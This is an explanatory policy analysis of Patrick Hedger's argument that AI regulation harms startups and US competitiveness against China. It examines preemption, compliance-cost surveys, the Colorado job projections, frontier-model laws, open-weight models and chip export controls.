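# Patrick Hedger's argument that AI regulation harms innovation and US competitiveness

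## Who Patrick Hedger is and what he argues

Patrick Hedger is an American policy advocate. He is director of policy at NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and previously ran the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group for limited government. He opposes regulating artificial intelligence (AI) products before they have hurt anyone. He argues that such rules slow useful work, burden small companies most, help China catch up and largely repeat existing laws. He wants Congress to write a few narrow rules and stop the states from writing their own. Many others in American technology policy make similar arguments.

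The dispute is as much about when rules apply as about how strict they are. An ex ante rule sets duties before a product causes harm, such as a safety test before release. An ex post rule imposes penalties or compensation after the harm, as fraud law does. Hedger mostly wants ex post rules, while AI safety advocates want at least some ex ante ones. "AI safety advocates" here means people and groups who want developers to have a duty to prevent severe harm, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of control over AI.

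### Posts and employers

Hedger came to AI from the free-market movement. According to his NetChoice staff biography, *Patrick Hedger*, he was director of policy at the FreedomWorks Foundation and a technology research fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute before joining the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. He was still the Alliance's executive director when he wrote about AI for *Reason* magazine in 2024. By January 2025 he was writing for NetChoice, whose staff list still listed him as director of policy in August 2026.

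NetChoice lobbies, testifies and sues states over internet laws. One principle in its *About Us* is that the internet "has thrived under light-touch regulation". For AI, light-touch regulation means few, narrow rules that lawmakers add only after a specific harm appears.

Several NetChoice members build AI models. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* named Google, Amazon, TikTok and X as members in 2026. An older list, which NetChoice's general counsel Bartlett Cleland gave a federal court in a suit from late 2024, also included Meta. Hedger has called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a member. His formal comments carry a note that NetChoice's views "do not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice members", so they may not reflect Google's or Meta's position.

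The membership is still relevant because Hedger argues largely on behalf of startups, while some of the world's largest companies pay dues to his employer. That doesn't make him wrong. He was making a similar case before he joined, and if regulation does shelter big incumbents, as people on his side often say, the biggest members would have some reason to welcome it.

### The texts, 2023 to 2025

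In late October 2023, President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make developers of the riskiest models notify the government and share their safety-test results. In a statement from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023), Hedger called the order "a stunning expansion of federal authority", worried that it might hinder American innovation, and said that Congress should legislate instead, based on "facts, not fear".

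In 2023, his organization went much further in an unsigned list of questions below his remarks. The organization predicted that formal government safety reviews would entrench large incumbents, warned of a tech sector as stunted as Europe's, and dismissed the idea that no agency has authority over AI. Hedger later made versions of all these points under his own name.

In his next article, *Antitrust May Smother the Power of AI*, Hedger (2024) wrote that the populist right had grown comfortable with antitrust because it mistrusted Big Tech. The article's thesis is that AI could help small firms compete with the giants if governments leave it alone.

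Hedger first made the argument in its present form in *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, a January 2025 NetChoice article about the final report of a bipartisan House task force. He granted that limiting AI's risks and keeping the United States ahead are "in fundamental tension". He praised the task force for wanting incremental rules about real outcomes, "not sci-fi fantasies", and for rejecting a new AI agency. The phrase "sci-fi fantasies" presumably refers to worries about runaway AI, and he gives no argument for dismissing them.

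Hedger then wrote two long comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The March 2025 comment, Hedger (2025), in *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, is his fullest account of the principles. By October the office was asking which federal rules hold AI back, and Hedger (2025), in *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, answered with a list that included documents with no legal force. He wanted the administration to rescind and revise the voluntary safety commitments that Biden's White House published in 2023, and to continue revising the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

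His reason is that state legislatures borrow from federal guidance. For example, Colorado's 2024 AI law gave companies that followed the NIST framework a defense against enforcement. A voluntary federal document can therefore become part of a binding state law. Hedger added that even dormant policies create costly uncertainty for investors, though he conceded that the voluntary commitments contained many sound ideas.

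### The argument in steps

Hedger spreads the argument over several texts. Assembled from the ones he signed or spoke, it runs like this:

1. Early rules cost more than they prevent. Regulators cannot foresee how people will misuse a new technology, and when they try to block every misuse they block good uses too.
2. The cost falls hardest on new firms, which cannot afford legal teams to track many sets of requirements.
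3. Lost pace helps China, which has nearly closed the gap with the United States.
4. Existing law already covers the real harms, such as fraud, discrimination and defamation.
5. Therefore governments should regulate late, narrowly and at the federal level.

Hedger's claim about early rules depends on whether they would do more harm than good, and so partly on his claim about existing law. If courts and agencies can already punish the harms that matter, waiting to regulate does little damage. Waiting could do great damage if some severe harm is beyond their reach or happens too fast for a lawsuit to help. The points about startups and China count against early regulation, but they cannot show that it would do more harm than good, since that also depends on what the rules would have prevented.

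Hedger wants AI rules to be both national and light. These are separate demands, and the first needs its own support. Hedger and NetChoice use "patchwork" to describe differing AI laws in up to 50 states, and they complain that a company must learn and comply with each one. A strict national licensing law would solve that problem but contradict the rest of the argument.

### Permissionless innovation and the Model T

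Hedger's first premise rests on the principle of permissionless innovation. He takes his definition from a 2016 paper by Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute: "Experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default." The exception is when there is a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Otherwise, innovation goes ahead and people deal with any problems later.

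The definition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, but its exception doesn't specify how much proof is enough or who judges it. An AI safety advocate could fully accept the principle and reply that the compelling case already exists for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The advocate could also object to the word "later", which implies that the damage will be repairable.

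Hedger calls the matching attitude in officials "regulatory humility". He argues that they should not try to predict the future, and that when problems develop, their rules should be "targeted, incremental, and sectoral". A sectoral approach leaves AI to the agencies that already oversee each field, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical AI and financial regulators handle AI in lending. He also counts stability as part of humility, because sudden shifts in tax or energy policy discourage investment too.

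Hedger thinks it "highly unlikely" that today's car industry would exist if all of today's car regulations had applied to the Ford Model T.

He is very probably right, because a carmaker of 1908 could not have met crash and emissions standards that rest on decades of later engineering. But he imagines imposing an entire mature rulebook on day one, which leaves open whether a few early requirements, such as brakes and headlamps, would have done any damage. Cars also hurt people one crash at a time, so lawmakers had years of accidents to learn from. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI's worst harms would arrive as gradually.

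### What Hedger favors

Hedger does want some regulation. The most developed proposal is a national privacy law, for which NetChoice has drafted a model bill. The bill would require companies and other bodies that hold data on more than 10,000 people to report breaches of sensitive information, let people see and delete their data, and let them opt out of its sale to third parties. Federal agencies and state attorneys general would enforce it, and organizations could show compliance by following approved self-regulatory guidelines. The bill would override state privacy laws. These are ex ante duties, so he evidently does not object to all such duties.

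He accepts "targeted regulatory updates" for AI where existing law has a proven gap, but does not specify which gaps he has in mind. He would also give existing agencies such as the FDA and NIST more resources and expertise. Several of his requests are not about AI rules. In March 2025, he asked the administration to settle antitrust cases against big technology companies, undo Biden-era merger-review changes and restore tax breaks for investment.

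In July 2026, Hedger signed comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on its proposal to treat some undisclosed design choices that make an AI product less accurate as possible deception of consumers. NetChoice (2026) asked for a safe harbor, a guarantee against liability, for companies whose models refuse in good faith to help with cyberattacks, child exploitation and similar harms. AI safety advocates could agree with most of that passage. The comments also place the duty to inform the public on the company that offers a product to the public, not on the laboratory that trained the underlying model, which advocates who want duties on developers would find harder to accept.

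### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The boldest attempt at it for AI was a ten-year federal pause on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Hedger welcomed the proposal through NetChoice, saying America can't lead "if we tie the hands of innovators", and urged Congress to follow up with legislation along the task force's lines.

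Supporters gradually scaled back the moratorium in the Senate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to states' acceptance of new federal broadband money. An unsigned NetChoice summary of its letter to senators uses the new name. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

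Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had at first backed the moratorium, turned against it because she wanted federal protections in place before Congress blocked state regulation. Hedger had been content to block the states first and add federal protections later. The Institute for Law & AI describes the failed text as replacing targeted state regulation "with nothing", and the text did not require Congress to pass federal rules afterwards.

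President Donald Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed December 11, 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. He also told the FTC to explain when federal law on deception displaces state AI rules. The order did not repeal any state law, which a president has no power to do.

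The unsigned part of NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork* overstates the effect of Trump's order by saying it "would preempt overly burdensome state rules". Hedger was more careful in his quoted remarks, calling the federal government "the appropriate regulator" and looking forward to national standards from the White House and Congress. In NetChoice's July 2026 comments to the FTC, he warned that the agency's guidance lacks the force of law and that a company relying on it against a state attorney general would have no viable defense.

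The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed every one of these federal moves, told the FTC on the same day that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Hedger and his opponents therefore largely agree on the legal point. Colorado, the main target, replaced its AI law in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

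In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for AI, which Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) describe as nonbinding in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, Hedger praised the framework's light-touch approach but expressed reservations about online age checks.

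In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override some state laws for three years and in return require frontier developers to meet reporting duties and undergo outside audits, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*. Hedger told NetChoice's readers that the draft was "a great start" but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. A safety group, however, complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

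A single federal rulebook can also impose heavy regulation. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn promotes a rival bill that would let individuals sue companies for training AI on their data or copyrighted work without explicit consent.

Obernolte and Trahan now have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November 2026 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Smith and co-authors (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January. That improves the odds for Trahan's version, under which states could keep adding stricter rules and companies would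 still have to track them state by state.

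## Costs to startups and open-source developers: theory, surveys and projections

Hedger's argument that regulation hurts small companies most starts with fixed costs. A compliance cost is what a firm spends to learn, meet and document its legal duties, and much of it does not grow with the firm. A lawyer takes about as long to read a statute for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. The large company spreads the cost over billions of dollars in sales, while a startup may have to pay it before it has sold anything. Hedger concluded in his 2024 *Reason* article that regulation tends to protect large companies from new competitors.

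The cost of complying with many states' AI laws depends on how similar their requirements are. As a hypothetical example, suppose each law would cost a company $100,000 to meet on its own. Fifty such laws would cost $5 million if the company had to start from scratch each time. If 90% of the work carried over, it would pay $100,000 for the first state and $10,000 for each of the other 49, or $590,000 in all.

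| Rules (invented example) | Cost | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law | $100,000 | 5% | 0.0005% |
| Fifty laws, no overlap | $5 million | 250% | 0.025% |
| Fifty laws, 90% overlap | $590,000 | 29.5% | 0.003% |
| Fifty laws, 90% overlap, small company exempt | $590,000 for the large company only | 0% | 0.003% |

A patchwork of laws could ruin the small company. Even with 90% overlap between the laws, compliance would take almost a third of its revenue. In every row where both companies must comply, including the row with a single law, the small company's burden relative to revenue is 10,000 times the large one's. One national rulebook would therefore lower the small company's costs but not its relative disadvantage, whereas an exemption would remove that disadvantage.

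State AI laws probably overlap heavily. In an unsigned article, NetChoice argues that a company operating nationwide is in effect bound by the most restrictive state law. If so, a company that complies with that law has already met most of the other states' requirements, and its costs are closer to those of one demanding law than of fifty. NetChoice could still fairly complain that one state is then setting policy for the country. In the same article, NetChoice counts more than 1,100 AI-related bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but few such bills become broad laws. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise research group, cited a count of only four states with a general AI framework in statute.

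Hedger opposes federal audits of frontier developers on behalf of NetChoice, whose members include Google and Amazon, and xAI is challenging Colorado's law in court. This opposition fits poorly with the claim, often made by people who use the fixed-cost argument, that large companies welcome regulation as a barrier against rivals. It doesn't refute the fixed-cost argument itself, because a rule can cost a large company money and still hurt its smaller rivals more. But it does suggest that these companies don't think the protection is worth the compliance costs. They have even less reason to want a law that exempts small firms, since they would bear those costs and get no protection.

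### Antitrust and the startup exit

Hedger's *Reason* article also blames antitrust policy. Investors in startups expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few large payoffs, which come when a company sells shares to the public or a bigger company buys it. On this view, if officials block big technology companies from buying startups, they remove some of the most likely buyers, and investors will invest less in new startups, including ones the big companies have never heard of.

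The mechanism is sound in itself, but it conflicts with the hope expressed in the article that AI will help small firms challenge the giants, because a startup that sells itself to Google no longer competes with it. Easy acquisitions may therefore produce more startups but fewer lasting rivals, and Hedger would need evidence on the size of both effects to show that competition increases overall. The argument also doesn't apply to AI safety rules, since a government could adopt them while approving every merger.

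### What European companies report

Hedger cites Europe as evidence that regulation is costly in practice. In October 2025 he told the White House that European startups attribute 45% of their technology costs to compliance, and that nearly two-thirds are delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. He cited a survey that the research firm Strand Partners conducted for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. In its summary of the survey, Amazon puts compliance at 40% of IT spending and does not limit the figure to startups.

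These are executives' estimates. Nolan (2025), in *‘Two-tier’ AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations*, reports that Strand Partners surveyed 1,000 business leaders and 1,000 members of the public across the European Union, Britain and Switzerland. For an earlier edition, Strand Partners recruited founders, chief executives and other top managers from online panels, 1,000 in each country, and weighted the answers. This is a reasonable way to learn what executives think, but few of them would know the share of spending offhand, so their answers are a poor measure of it.

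The figure also covers compliance in general, and the EU's AI Act had barely begun to apply when Amazon published the results in February 2025, so most of the 40% must come from other rules. If both percentages are right, startups spend only a slightly larger share of their technology budgets on compliance than the average business does. The fixed-cost argument would suggest a much wider gap, although a share of technology spending is not the same as a share of revenue.

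Amazon used the survey to warn that large companies were lagging behind startups. It reported that 68% of startups had adopted AI, compared with 53% of large enterprises, and that 37% of startups were creating new AI-driven products, compared with 13% of large enterprises. Tanuja Randery, the Amazon Web Services executive whom Nolan interviewed, partly blamed the lag on large companies' difficulty in keeping up with regulation. This explanation is close to the reverse of Hedger's point. The comparison favors startups, though, because Amazon counted only startups with AI as an integral part of their products or services.

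The 2026 edition covered 17,000 businesses. Amazon puts compliance at 42% of their technology spending and reports that 81% of businesses have seen compliance costs rise over three years. It also says that 38% of European startups would consider moving out of Europe to grow. Far fewer actually leave. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* cites an estimate from the European Commission's research center that between 3.3% and 4.3% of venture-backed startups move their headquarters. That is still ten times the rate for comparable companies without venture capital, so Europe does lose some of the firms that Hedger worries about most. The rate alone can't show whether they left to escape regulation or to be near American investors.

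NetChoice's unsigned article relies on a different survey, from the App Association, a trade group for small technology companies. The article says that small technology companies in the EU and Britain each lose an average of $109,000 to $375,000 per year because regulation delays their access to AI models and their own launches. According to the App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), the polling firm TechnoMetrica surveyed owners and senior managers at 557 companies online in August and September 2025. The companies had up to 250 employees and median revenue of $2.15 million.

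No company reported losing those sums. The App Association calculated them in two parts:

- **Lost revenue.** It multiplied median revenue by the 29% of firms that said delays had cost them clients or revenue opportunities, and then by an assumed loss of 5% to 10%. The result is $31,000 to $62,000.
- **Lost savings.** It started with operating expenses of $1.75 million and assumed a delay of 3 to 12 months. It then multiplied by the 85% of firms that save money with AI, the 60% that face delays, an assumed 50% of savings that depend on the delayed models, and 70% to allow for workarounds. The result is $78,000 to $313,000.

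The calculation of lost savings contains a serious mistake. It includes the share of firms that save money but omits how much they save, a median of 8.9% of costs in the survey. The formula therefore treats AI as if it could eliminate all of a firm's operating expenses. Multiplying by 8.9% reduces the lost savings to between about $7,000 and $28,000, and the total to between $38,000 and $90,000. Even that total is probably too high, because the pollsters seem to have asked only delayed firms about lost clients. Only 7% of those asked said that delays had no effect on them, though 29% of all firms had the same access as companies elsewhere. If only delayed firms were asked, about 17% of all firms lost clients or opportunities, and the total falls to between $26,000 and $65,000.

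Some of those delays may have little to do with AI regulation. The survey asked whether firms got AI tools later than firms in the United States or elsewhere, and companies delay European launches for many reasons. Separately, 59% of developers in Europe said that regulation had delayed their own products. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) notes that 44% of small American firms said the same. The United States has no law comparable to the AI Act, so the difference of about 15 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of Europe's rules than the 59%.

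NetChoice leaves out what the same European managers thought of regulation. Sixty-one percent expected it to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. Fifty-nine percent thought additional rules would strengthen innovation, and 15% thought they would weaken it. The largest group, 43%, expected compliance to cost $5,000 to $25,000 a year or take 50 to 200 staff hours, while 5% expected it to cost more than $100,000. Like their account of delays, these answers are opinions, and the managers may be wrong about what helps them, but anyone who trusts that account should also take their view of the rules seriously.

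Hedger's argument finds better support in studies of what investors and developers did after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect. The Common Sense Institute summarizes research which found that monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 17% to 26% compared with the United States, and that the average deal raised 34% to 40% less. Another study found that many mobile apps disappeared and that the number of new ones halved. The GDPR binds small companies as well as large ones, so these findings are better evidence about broad laws than about laws that apply only to large companies.

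### The Colorado job projections

The largest numbers in NetChoice's article are projections based on Colorado's 2024 AI law. The law regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers had to document their systems, and the businesses using them had to manage the risk of discrimination, assess each system every year and let people appeal. NetChoice warned that the law would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030, and that similar rules nationwide would mean 713,000 fewer.

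The Common Sense Institute produced the Colorado figure with a commercial model of the regional economy. The institute assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services, and the model estimated that this increase would lead to about 40,000 lost jobs in 2030. The institute said it chose 1% as a conservative figure, partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small cost would do damage. Because the 1% was an assumption, the results can't show whether compliance would have cost that much. The institute also mostly left out benefits to consumers.

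Other assumptions in the same study lead to very different estimates. When the institute assumed that employers' spending on human resources technology would rise by 10%, it estimated 1,480 lost jobs. For AI developers, it assumed that venture investment would grow more slowly, by percentages taken from a GDPR study, and estimated 328 or 764 lost jobs. When it cut the technology sector's whole contribution to economic growth by about 40%, it estimated 30,359.

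The national figure comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, where Crenshaw and Richards (2025) ran a 1% fall in productivity through the same kind of model. They write that the Common Sense Institute "projects" this fall for Colorado. But the institute took the figure from a Florida study, which it said rested solely on an assumption, and asked what would happen if Colorado had the same fall. NetChoice went further and wrote that a single state's policy choice "risks slowing national productivity by one percent".

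The two job figures are inconsistent. Colorado has a little under 2% of the country's population, so 40,000 jobs there would correspond to more than two million nationally, about three times the Chamber's number. Part of the gap could be real, because a state law can push business into neighboring states and a national law cannot. But the estimates are also based on different harms, one on higher costs in six industries and the other on lower productivity across the economy. Crenshaw and Richards offer a third estimate of 92,000 lost jobs, based on slower AI investment by small businesses.

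These projections will never be tested, because the law never took effect. Colorado postponed it to June 30, 2026 and replaced it in May. The new law drops the general duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law still requires transparency, disclosure and recordkeeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the new law, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

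A law can do harm before it takes effect. An opinion article by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) cites a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that the passage of the state's AI law helped cause technology companies to leave. Uncertainty about who had to comply could plausibly have had that effect, though the Chamber is a business lobby that opposed the law, so it is not a neutral source. Hedger can fairly cite the episode as an example of a state legislating broadly and then retreating, but it also shows that a state can correct an AI law without Congress.

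### Size thresholds in California and New York

AI safety advocates can accept much of the fixed-cost argument and reply that it doesn't apply to the laws they care about most. California's SB 53, which the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project helped sponsor, applies only to companies that train the largest models, and New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same scope. Both states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An earlier version of New York's law combined that threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, which gives a sense of the scale. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have further duties.

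The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York will require similar frameworks and incident reports from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

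A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has none of these duties. A young laboratory that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue would have only the lighter ones. In a commentary on the EU's similar rules for the most capable models, Fortune (2025) estimated that about ten companies worldwide build such models and said that they "are not garage startups". The advocates' reply is strong for these laws, but it is not a defense of laws like Colorado's, which covered ordinary employers and lenders, or California's new privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules, which Crenshaw and Richards say will cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year.

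Opponents answer that legislators can lower the thresholds, and that a threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so duties there could grow without another legislative vote. So far, however, the rules have become lighter. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90% to bring them closer to California's, and Colorado weakened its law before enforcing it.

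Another objection is that duties on a model affect everyone who builds on it. When California enacted SB 53, the American Innovators Network warned in *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that regulating at the model level could create a 50-state patchwork and hurt small companies. Many developers do rely on other companies' models; 69% of the European developers in the App Association's survey use OpenAI's. A model developer could pass on its compliance costs by raising prices, but even $590,000 is trivial when spread over the customers of a company with $20 billion in revenue. A delayed release would do more damage. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report, which shouldn't delay a release much. The outside audits in the Great American AI Act could take longer, so Hedger's objection to them is stronger.

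### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, often loosely called open source, are models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. They matter to small companies, which can run and adapt them without paying a large laboratory for access. In the App Association's survey, 28% of developers used open-source or local models.

Hedger does not appear to have published a detailed position on open-weight models. In his October 2025 comment, he lists a Biden-era report on models with "widely available weights" among many policies that deserve review and possible repeal, but he doesn't explain what was wrong with it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance issued a policy brief on AI in January 2024, while Hedger was its executive director. The group's announcement of the brief, *TPA Releases Policy Brief Regarding Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), calls for incremental, light-touch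 rules and does not mention open-weight models.

The general argument for sparing these models from regulation is that once the weights are public, the developer can't see who is using them, block a dangerous user or withdraw a faulty version. A legal duty to monitor use or shut a model down would therefore be impossible to meet, and in practice would ban open release. Liability for what others do with modified copies could have the same effect. A large company could respond by selling access to a closed model instead, but the startups and researchers who relied on the free one would lose it.

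Safety advocates draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because nobody can recall a released model, the last chance to prevent harm is before release. Users can strip out a model's safeguards with further training, and a penalty imposed after the harm doesn't remove the copies already in circulation. This is a good reason to test the most capable models before publishing their weights, but a weak one for restricting smaller models, which add little to what a malicious person can already do.

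Both positions are compatible with a rule that requires developers to do only what they can control. An open-weight developer can test a model and publish the results before release as easily as any other developer, and most of SB 53's duties are of that kind. A model that fails the test is a harder case. Keeping its weights private protects the public only if no one else releases an equally capable model, and Chinese laboratories now publish the best open-weight models.

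## Competition with China: comparisons between countries

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that came close to the best American ones. Two months later Hedger told the White House that the American lead was "tenuous" and that China had rapidly closed the gap, whatever methods DeepSeek had used. In his October comment he cited Europe as a warning against heavy rules. He also borrowed a definition of winning from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who said it means "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack".

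Regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China only if the lead is short and the rules delay American developers by a noticeable part of it. The delay also has to matter compared with other differences between the two countries, such as their access to chips and capital.

### How large the American lead is

Most measures from 2026 show an American lead of less than a year. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that American companies had built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. This is a fair estimate of the Chinese lag because Chinese laboratories publish the best open-weight models.

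Official testers have rated Chinese models lower than the companies' own reports do. DeepSeek described its V4 model as roughly equal to current American models. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it closer to GPT-5, an OpenAI model eight months older, and concluded that the gap with American models was widening, according to The Decoder.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the top American models in a ranking of front-end coding. The Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was premature, though it captures the mood in Washington and Silicon Valley. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17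 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

Other figures make the gap look very small. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at around 3% in the autumn, down from 15% earlier in the year. A percentage is hard to convert into time because scores bunch together as models near the top of a test. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model matched an earlier American one within 93 days but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

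These results are mostly consistent. Chinese developers match a given American model after roughly three to eight months, by which time American companies have released newer ones. Hedger is right that the lead is small, but it has lasted several years.

### What a delay would cost

Hedger doesn't estimate how many weeks a safety rule would delay an American developer. American developers have stayed ahead of Chinese developers since California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, but nobody can observe how far ahead they would have been without it.

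Hedger's worry about American competitiveness is much more serious for rules that slow the whole pace of development than for rules that cause a fixed delay. Suppose the American lead is four months and a mandatory test holds up every American release by two weeks. The lead shrinks to three and a half months and stays there, provided that developers keep working on the next model during the test. If regulation instead slows all American development by 10% and China's pace doesn't change, the United States loses 1.2 months of its lead each year, and the lead is gone in a little over three years.

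*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, recently chose to delay training its next model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a six-week delay in training pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. No law required Anthropic's pause, so the figure doesn't measure how much a law would set back US developers, but it illustrates why a training delay may not shorten the US lead by its full length.

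A late American release may also delay China. Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and they can't distill a model until it is released. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder, and this has already slowed Chinese development, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). So part of the delay that a release rule imposes on American companies would also affect their imitators. This doesn't help if the rule slows research inside American laboratories, or if Chinese developers learn to manage without distilling American models.

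### Chips and the limits on exporting them

Computing power probably matters more to the gap than any American safety law. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. A vice-president at the cloud business of Tencent, another Chinese company, also called the shortage of computing resources the most severe problem. Both would like the bans lifted, but Brookings also describes Chinese laboratories as short of computing power, because of export controls and limited capital.

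In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they were short of chips. But a source that Hedger himself cites also emphasizes computing power. For the claim that China is catching up, he cites a commentary by Lennart Heim of RAND, a research institute, whose title continues "but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere", by which Heim means computing power.

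A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 gives an early indication of how much chips matter. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in overseas data centers without importing them, and the rule now requires licenses for large amounts of such computing. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027.

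These are anonymous forecasts, and Moonshot's describes a worst case. Chinese companies may also find ways around the rule. Z.ai has released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips to build Kimi K3, and that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Even so, an extra six months between releases would be far longer than any delay that having to publish a safety framework could plausibly cause.

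Hedger wants looser export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world and controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In October Hedger complained that the administration had still not formally rescinded it or written a replacement.

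He listed five gains from expanding abroad:

- American companies would get training data in more languages and from more cultures.
- More users would generate more data, which would improve the models and attract still more users.
- Data centers closer to users would respond faster.
- Local data centers would satisfy laws that require companies to store data within a country.
- American rules on matters such as safety and free speech could become the global norm.

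These commercial advantages are real, but most of them come from American companies running services abroad, so they are much weaker reasons for selling chips to anyone who wants them. Hedger also supports his case by quoting the observation that AI systems tend to perform better with more computing power, but that is equally a reason to keep computing power away from a rival.

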